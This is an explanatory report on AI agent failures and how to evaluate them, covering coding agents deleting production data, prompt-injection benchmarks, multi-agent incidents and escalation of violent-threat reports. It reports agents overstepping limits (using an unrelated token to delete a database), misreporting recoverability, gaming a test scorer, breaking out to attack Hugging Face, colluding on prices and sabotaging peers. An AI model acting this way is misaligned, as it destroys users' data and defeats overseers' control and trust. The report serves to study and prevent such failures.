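PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car-rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live records. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours later, founder Jer Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

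The accounts agree on the main events. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, which immediately deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

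The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware, he posted that Railway had recovered the data.

The accounts differ about the backups. Crane wrote before the recovery and described what he could see. He said the backups had vanished with the volume because Railway stored both together, and he cited a line in Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Some later summaries do not reflect the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*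 (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, still lists the backups as deleted and the data loss as significant. It also gives a 30-hour outage. That figure apparently comes from Crane's post, where it refers to how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were already working from the old backup.

The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's design did not make the choice obvious. Both could be right, because the narrower tokens were limited in where they worked, while Crane wanted to limit what a token could do. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database.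 But if Crane had needed to manage domains in production, a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the volume there.

Four separate faults contributed to the loss:

| | What happened | What would have prevented or reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It deleted a volume without being asked and without checking what the volume held | Asking Crane, or looking up the volume first |
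| Credential | A token with access to the whole account was in a file the agent could read | A narrower token, or none on that computer |
| Permission | Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately | A delay, or confirmation through a channel the agent can't use |
| Backups | The customer couldn't see or restore recent ones | Copies that a deletion of the volume can't affect |

The model's error was serious. Crane had included safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is not a reliable record of why it acted, but this one fits the events. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally,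 that rule does not cover storage volumes. Written instructions can easily leave such gaps, whereas a token without delete permission blocks deletion whichever command the agent tries.

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not, so how reversible the deletion was depended on which of the two the agent used. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups. Railway also recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, where the user chooses which projects the agent can reach and tokens expire quickly. An agent limited to a fixed set of tools can still misuse a permitted one, and an agent that can also run commands could again find a token in a file and bypass the MCP server, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that with a fixed set of tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

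### Other deletions

A similar case nine months earlier involved Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025 the agent deleted live business data belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, and the main problem was that development and production shared one database, which he had not expected.

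The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did so anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack called the affair largely a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. The damage was reversible, but Lemkin's main source of information about whether it could be reversed was the agent that had caused it.

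Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. This enforced limit is better than another warning to the agent, but it leaves a gap. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies any structural changes the agent made in the development database to the production database, including deletions of columns and tables. An evaluator should therefore test what happens to live data after publication, as well as whether the agent can change it directly.

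In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. It treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they led to. It also damaged the project's version history beyond repair, and Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. At that rate of deletion, a developer who stopped the agent after one minute would still have lost about 28,000 files. The evidence is thin because the story rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes.

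A more widely shared incident from that autumn may not have involved AI. The finished second series of a Swedish reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, was deleted from a production company's server. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported in October that an AI agent deleted the series, and Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its finding is the only one based on an investigation. A backup had also failed, so the editors had to recut the series from the raw footage, as they would have whether a person or an agent had deleted it, and TV4 moved the launch to 2027.

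### Would a better model have declined?

Crane pointed out that he was already using Anthropic's flagship model in a leading coding tool, with explicit safety rules. He was anticipating the argument that the models were at fault in these incidents and that better ones will not make such mistakes.

Newer models have since deleted data too. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped all 22 tables of a developer's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The developer complained that weaker models had never done this. The CyberSec Guru reports that Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, was supposed to clear a cache for an Indian heritage project, but misplaced quotation marks made its command delete far more. Users have reported similar losses with other companies' agents in unconfirmed posts on those companies' forums. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex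 App for Windows* describes the loss of about 240 gigabytes to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. *CRITICAL BUG* blames Google's Antigravity for wiping a hard drive and says the software ran commands automatically by default.

The problem has persisted as models have improved, but these cases don't show that better models don't help. Nobody knows how many tasks each model completed without incident, and people give newer models more access and longer tasks. The developer who had no trouble with weaker models is only one person and may have given them less demanding tasks.

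A model can decline a destructive action on those grounds only if it recognises that the action is destructive. The PocketOS agent had good reason to stop, since nobody had asked for the deletion and the token it used was meant for another purpose. A model with better judgement might well have refused. In several other cases the command looked harmless. The Opus 5 agent was comparing two versions of a database's structure with a tool called Prisma, which needs a disposable database and always empties it without asking for confirmation. The agent gave it the address of the live database. In a case reported by Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on the engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete, and Claude Code destroyed his live website. Amazon's cloud support team helped him recover the data. Greater willingness to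 refuse would not have helped in either case, but greater knowledge or more careful checking might have.

Prisma's developers blame their own tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that agents often bypass warnings, partly because the error message names the option that turns the warning off. The new version of Prisma has no command for wiping a database and no longer needs a disposable database. Madden is promoting a product, but his reasoning is sound, because no agent can mistakenly run a command that doesn't exist, whichever model it uses. He also admits that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database's password and connects to it directly.

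A simple calculation shows how the model and the permissions contribute:

expected yearly loss = tasks per year × chance of a destructive attempt × chance that nothing blocks it × loss after recovery

Suppose a company gives its agents 20,000 tasks a year, and one in 10,000 leads to an attempt to delete something important (these figures are invented). If nothing blocks the attempts, the company can expect two such deletions a year. A model ten times as careful would reduce that to one every five years. Keeping the old model but adding limits that block 95% of attempts would reduce it to one every ten years. Doing both would reduce it to one a century, if the limits work equally well against the new model's mistakes. Reliable backups reduce the harm from each deletion, whichever model the company uses.

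A better model would help, but that is a weak reason to postpone the other measures, some of which take little effort. Railway, for example, changed its API within days of the deletion. Restricting permissions helps least when the job itself is risky. An agent that corrects customers' addresses needs permission to change them, and it could enter 5,000 wrong ones without exceeding its permissions. In such cases the company has to rely on the model's accuracy, a cap on the number of changes, and a way to reverse them.

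### What agent security tests measure

The best-known test of prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It puts an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack messaging workspace and gives it 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. In 629 security tests, the researchers place an attacker's instruction with a different goal in the text that the agent's tools return. A program then inspects the simulated accounts and messages to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

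Both results matter because an agent that ignored every email would be secure but useless, and a weak model may resist an attack only because it can't complete the attacker's task. In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector for injected text lowered this to 8%.

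Those rates held only for the attacks the researchers had tried. In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute reported on attacks that testers had developed specifically against an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo's environments, the strongest earlier attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

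Later tests have therefore reported how success grows with repeated attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

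1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figure for 100 is much lower, so some of the scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Newer models may resist more attacks. Even so, a company whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers should look at the figure for many attempts, because a determined attacker can send more than one.

### Why a score does not carry over to other tools

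A benchmark score applies to a model with a particular set of tools, and changing the tools changes what the score means. The same 3% attack success rate might mean a few wrong calendar entries for one agent and a few fraudulent payments for another. A new tool also makes new attacker goals possible, and the benchmark has no cases for them. The scaffold matters too, as Litvak found with phishing emails.

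The tests above also deal with attacks, whereas the deletions were accidents, so an agent that resisted every injection in AgentDojo could still delete the wrong volume.

The PocketOS case shows how a company can test one route and miss another. Crane reports that when he told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, about the deletion, Cooper replied that it should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own built-in agent, which has a fixed set of tools and must present any destructive change for review. If Cooper meant those tests, they may have been good, but the deletion came from another company's agent, which used an older part of the API and a token from a file.

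An evaluator can simulate this kind of accident with a planted-case test. She copies the company's staging environment, breaks a credential, and leaves a fake token in a nearby file. The token does nothing except record its use. Then she gives the agent a routine task a few hundred times. If it never touches the token in 300 runs, the true rate in that situation is probably below 1%, which may still be too high for a company that runs thousands of tasks a week. She should also send the deletion request herself, with a real token and a disposable database, to find out whether anything blocks it.

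A test of an agent's access limits has to use a disposable target because the limits may not work. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to build a *sandbox*, a closed area meant to keep agents' files separate from the rest of his machine. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) reports that the agent tested the sandbox by trying to delete his home directory, and the sandbox failed.

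The last step is to restore the deleted data by the same route the company would use in an emergency. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes an investor whose agent deleted more than 15,000 family photos with a command that bypassed the computer's Trash folder. Standard recovery tools failed, and he got the photos back only because Apple's support staff showed him how to restore them from iCloud. A company that had tested recovery only from the Trash folder would have wrongly concluded that its agent's deletions were reversible. The evaluator needs to repeat these tests whenever the company adds a tool, issues a token with broader access or changes the model.

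## Many agents acting at once

Limiting what each agent can do doesn't limit what many agents do together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. The agents had no way to agree on turns, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One agent making repeated requests would have been a minor nuisance, but in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

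A *population-level property* is a safety property of a group of agents that an evaluator can't establish by testing a single agent. Examples are how well the agents coordinate, how far one agent's error spreads, and how often many agents fail together because they run on the same or similar models. These are deployment-level properties because they depend on how the model is deployed. One company may run a single copy, while another may run hundreds that share files and messages.

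### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. The hospital examples here are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two agents each assume that the other has ordered a blood test |
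| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two wards' agents keep cancelling each other's bed bookings |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want competition | Two suppliers' agents keep the price of gloves high |

Agents can come into conflict even when none of them misbehaves. Each ward's agent may be doing exactly what its own staff asked, so training agents to serve their users better would not end the dispute over beds.

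Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors behind these failures. Agents may have private information or be unable to make promises that others can trust. Small changes in how agents are connected can have large effects, and agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops. Competition can favour aggressive agents. A group may gain abilities or goals that no member has. Attackers can exploit the links between agents. The factors overlap, and the taxonomy doesn't include the likelihood of each failure.

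### How errors spread

Hammond and colleagues tested how much factual accuracy is lost when one model's output becomes the next model's input. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

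A steady loss of about 6% per rewrite would produce that fall. An evaluator who checked only one rewrite would find about 90% of answers still correct, and might reasonably accept that. Some of the loss may be harmless, because a short version for teenagers can leave out a fact without getting anything wrong. Both models are old, so the exact rate matters less than the fact that small losses add up.

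Harmful instructions can spread quickly between agents. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Gu and others in which a single manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents as they interacted normally. The number of steps needed to compromise the network grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if one agent were compromised at the start and the number doubled at every step, it would pass a million after 20 steps.

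An error can also grow as it passes between parts with separate jobs. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, a second service classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Testing each part separately could easily miss this mistake, because it comes from how the crisis service processes the messages the database added.

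### When checkers fail together

Companies often add AI checkers to catch errors before they spread. Suppose three checkers read every prescription and each misses 10% of wrong doses. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If they always miss the same errors, the second and third checkers add nothing and 10% get through.

Three checkers that share even a small blind spot let through far more errors than independent checkers would. Suppose each checker misses 10% of wrong doses. If 2% of wrong doses contain a kind of error that all three miss, and their misses are otherwise independent, together they let through about 2.05% of wrong doses, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that fully independent checkers would. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could never bring the figure below 2%.

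Testers can measure the combined miss rate directly by planting known errors and counting how many get past every checker. Out of 300 planted errors, independent checkers would probably let through none or one, checkers with a shared blind spot about six, and checkers that always fail together about 30. The planted errors must include a realistic number of difficult ones, or the test won't reveal the blind spot.

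Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM tests, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most of them with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had made them. A hospital that buys two leading models from rival suppliers may therefore find that they share more mistakes than it expected.

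These percentages can't be used directly in the calculation about checkers, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are plausible enough that people also tend to choose them. But a checker that compares another agent's answer with its own will miss an error if both gave the same wrong answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

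A newer test suggests that voting doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the group "knows" the answer.

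### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code, and had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A researcher from Redwood Research joined METR's investigators.

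OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and on 8 July an agent with an apparently impossible task used it to leave a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack intensified on 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of these servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

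The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test scored them. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. After reading the benchmark's paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each code, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. METR analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records.

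They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the code, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's account explains more about why so many agents were looking for help. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. This is plausible, but METR did not investigate it.

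The figures for messages and participants are more reliable than those for motives. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and did not have time to check the motive labels closely. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the analysis was misleading. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation's seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested.

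### What a test of one agent could have shown

Several causes of the break-in would have been visible in a single agent. An evaluator could give the agent an impossible task and record whether it stops, cheats or attacks something outside the task. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt, so this tendency is a modified disposition.

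The evaluator could also show one agent a fake message board with posts from invented agents, including an order to proceed. This would measure how easily the agent follows its peers and whether it warns a human. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting someone, and none of those agents did. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

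None of these tests could have predicted what happened when the agents pooled their discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 500 can find a way out of its test environment. An evaluator who tests 100 separate agents has an 18% chance of seeing at least one escape. Among 1,200 separate agents, two or three would get out on average. There is a 91% chance that at least one of the 1,200 finds a way out, and if the agents can exchange messages, all of them can then use it.

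A group can also learn things that no isolated agent could. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer run. On the board, agents persuaded others to submit early and leave behind a program that reported what the scorer did. Some accepted that this might make them fail their own tasks. METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched several of the group's results.

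When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been easier to recruit than most, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for agents in general. To separate the board's effect from the effect of which agents found it, an evaluator would have to give randomly chosen agents access to a board and compare them with agents that have none.

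The test environment was itself a deployment, with models, tools, a shared service, connections to other systems, and OpenAI staff on call who had seen earlier warning signs. OpenAI stresses that the test did not reflect its products, which have more safeguards. Likewise, good results for ChatGPT would have revealed little about the safety of the test environment, because the test used a different scaffold and put many more agents in contact with one another.

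### Varying the number, the channels and the models

Anthropic's experiments changed one feature of a group at a time. In one, between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. As the number of agents grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the finished code fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well while also sharing work. An evaluator who counted only accepted changes would have wrongly concluded that the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents were coordinating.

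Another experiment varied how agents could communicate. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list, so banning private messages would not have prevented collusion.

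A group of agents can also make worse decisions than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they had in common favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%.

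Newer models sometimes handled conflict better. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, though sometimes only after one had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

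Teams may also behave less ethically than individual agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 business tasks in which profit or another business goal conflicted with people's welfare. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent declined to target the most profitable customers, and scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed offering people in poor areas loans that would refinance automatically, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

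The transcripts suggest this happened because agents working on a narrow part of the job lost sight of the ethical problem, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised it. Shen and colleagues also tried flat, hierarchical and other team structures, but the structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more, and the gap was far smaller with Opus 4.5. All the tasks put business and ethics in conflict, so the results don't show how often teams would behave this way on ordinary tasks.

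There is less evidence about mixing different models. Anthropic's agents were all Claude models, but Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If they all used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each employer used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Mixing models helped, but much less than independent choices would have. Some of that 20% may have been rejected correctly because they were poorly suited to the job.

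An organisation could run a similar comparison before it deploys a group of agents. It would give the same work to agents that can't communicate, to agents that can, and to a connected group with a mix of models, keeping the total amount of computing equal. Evaluators could plant a false claim in one agent's files and count how many others repeat it. They should also test groups larger than the planned one, because problems that are rare among 10 agents may be common among 80. Each condition needs many separate runs, because connected agents can all follow one early mistake. A single run with 100 connected agents is therefore closer to one observation than to 100.

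## Escalation paths inside organisations

METR found that a few agents in the Hugging Face break-in considered alerting a human, but none did. A warning protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A person who approves an agent's actions one by one can block a bad one, but many problems are first noticed elsewhere, such as in a flagged conversation or a tester's vague doubt. How far such a warning gets depends on the organisation's *escalation path*, the steps that take it to someone with the authority to act.

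### Six links in a chain

Suppose the pharmacist who stopped the daily methotrexate dose wants the hospital to fix its assistant before she misses a wrong dose. Her warning has to pass through six steps. The pass rates and delays in this example are invented.

| Link | What happens | Owner | Pass rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A pharmacist notices the wrong dose and reports it | Duty pharmacist | 90% | 1 hour |
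| First review | Someone reads the report and sees that the dose came from the assistant | Patient-safety officer | 80% | 1 day |
| Expert review | A doctor checks whether the assistant repeats the error | Head of clinical software | 90% | 2 days |
| Decision | Someone decides whether to switch off dosing answers | Medical director | 90% | 1 day |
| Action | Someone switches them off | IT manager on call | 95% | 4 hours |
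| Outside notification | The hospital tells the supplier, which can warn other hospitals | Head of clinical software | 80% | 3 days |

A link's *pass rate* is the share of genuine problems reaching it that get through to the next link. Multiplying the first five rates gives the chance that a genuine problem leads to action:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.55

The hospital fails to act on nearly half of the genuine problems, even though no single link in the escalation path looks bad. Only 44% of the genuine problems reach the supplier. The delays before action total a little over four days, during which an assistant that gives a dangerous dose every ten hours would give about ten more.

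Perfect detection would raise the 55% only to 62%. If the medical director's post is vacant and nobody else may make the decision, that link's pass rate is zero, and so is the pass rate of the whole path, however alert the pharmacists are. Naming an owner for each link makes it less likely that two people will each assume the other has dealt with a report. Each owner also needs a deputy, or a warning that arrives on Friday night may wait until Monday.

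Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each rate describes the problems that reach that link. An error subtle enough to get past most pharmacists may also puzzle the patient-safety officer. An evaluator should therefore follow the same cases from start to finish, because combining rates from separate tests could make the result too optimistic.

### Rare threats among many users

Chatbot companies have a similar escalation path for users who may be planning violence. Real threats are rare among these cases, and a wrong decision can harm the user as well as the public.

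Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. Its detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 1,100 is a real threat. Reviewers recognise 80% of the 90 real threats, or 72. The people who decide on referrals report half of those 72 to the police, so 36 of the original 100 are reported.

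Of the 64 threats that the company does not report, the detector misses 10, the reviewers close 18 and the decision-makers decline to refer 36. A perfect detector would increase the number of reported threats from 36 to 40. Raising the referral rate from 50% to 80% would increase the number to about 58, so the referral rule is the more obvious place to improve.

But a looser rule also reports more innocent people. If the reviewers clear 99% of the false flags, 1,000 innocent users reach the decision-makers alongside the 72 real threats.

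| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real threats referred | 50% | 90% |
| Share of innocent users referred | 10% | 50% |
| Real threats reported | 36 | 65 |
| Innocent people reported | 100 | 500 |

The loose rule leads to reports on 29 more real threats and 400 more innocent people, or about 14 innocent people for each extra threat. Many people would accept that if a report led to a polite phone call, but fewer would if it led to armed officers at a teenager's door. People who expect to be reported, including some the chatbot might have persuaded to get help, may also stop confiding violent thoughts to it.

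The loss of privacy happens earlier and is much the same under either rule, because staff have to read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent users. At ten minutes per user, this would take roughly ten full-time staff a year. A more cautious detector, which found 70% of real threats and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other users, would spare 90,000 of those people from having their conversations read. If nothing else changed, it would also lower the number of reported threats from 36 to 28.

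### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the authorities, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

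In a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described how the company had handled the suspected shooter's ChatGPT account. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to judge whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Staff had debated whether to contact them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026).

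Detection therefore worked, and the first review worked at least well enough to lead to a ban. The warning went no further than the decision on whether to escalate it. This could have happened even if everyone had applied the rule correctly, because the attack was eight months away and perhaps nothing was imminent in June 2025. A rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people who think about violence for a long time before acting.

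The ban, the action link in the chain, removed Van Rootselaar's account but did not stop her from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed her second one. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The News International cites an earlier Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested ways around the safety restrictions after the ban.

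O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible. The criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. That is reassuring about this one account, but OpenAI made the judgement knowing what happened later. The judgement also doesn't show how many harmless accounts the same criteria would send to the police.

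In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to revise its criteria before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention reviewing accounts that staff had closed under the old criteria. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to its recent bans for violence, it might have referred this account before the attack.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a fuller description of its escalation path, *Our commitment to community safety*. According to this document, automated systems flag accounts and trained staff assess them in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. Staff have limited access to user data and work under confidentiality rules. A small number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and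 credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against bans, which helps OpenAI find cases where it was too harsh. But nobody appeals when OpenAI wrongly dismisses a real threat, so it has to look for those errors itself.

The description gives no pass rates or delays. In October OpenAI added one figure, reporting over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for any earlier quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) both point out. Without knowing how many referrals concerned real threats, outsiders can't tell whether a higher number would be good news. In the invented example, moving from the strict rule to the loose one raises total referrals from 136 to 565, and most of the additional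 referrals are of innocent people. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, with "relevant data", in early 2027.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of the company's police referrals for violence. This is partly because US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it, and software can match known images automatically. US law has no comparable general requirement to report violent plans, and deciding whether a teenager's violent story is a plan takes judgement.

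OpenAI has also added responses that don't depend on a referral. It said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that repeated endings might lead to a temporary account pause. Since July, parents can receive an alert that OpenAI has deactivated their teenager's account for violence, but only if they had already linked it to their own. An automatic response has almost no delay, and a parent may know things that no reviewer could.

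### The dispute over who decided

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. The British Columbia government then sued, asserting that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Nobody can now establish whether a call would have prevented it, because that depends on what the police would have done with the information.

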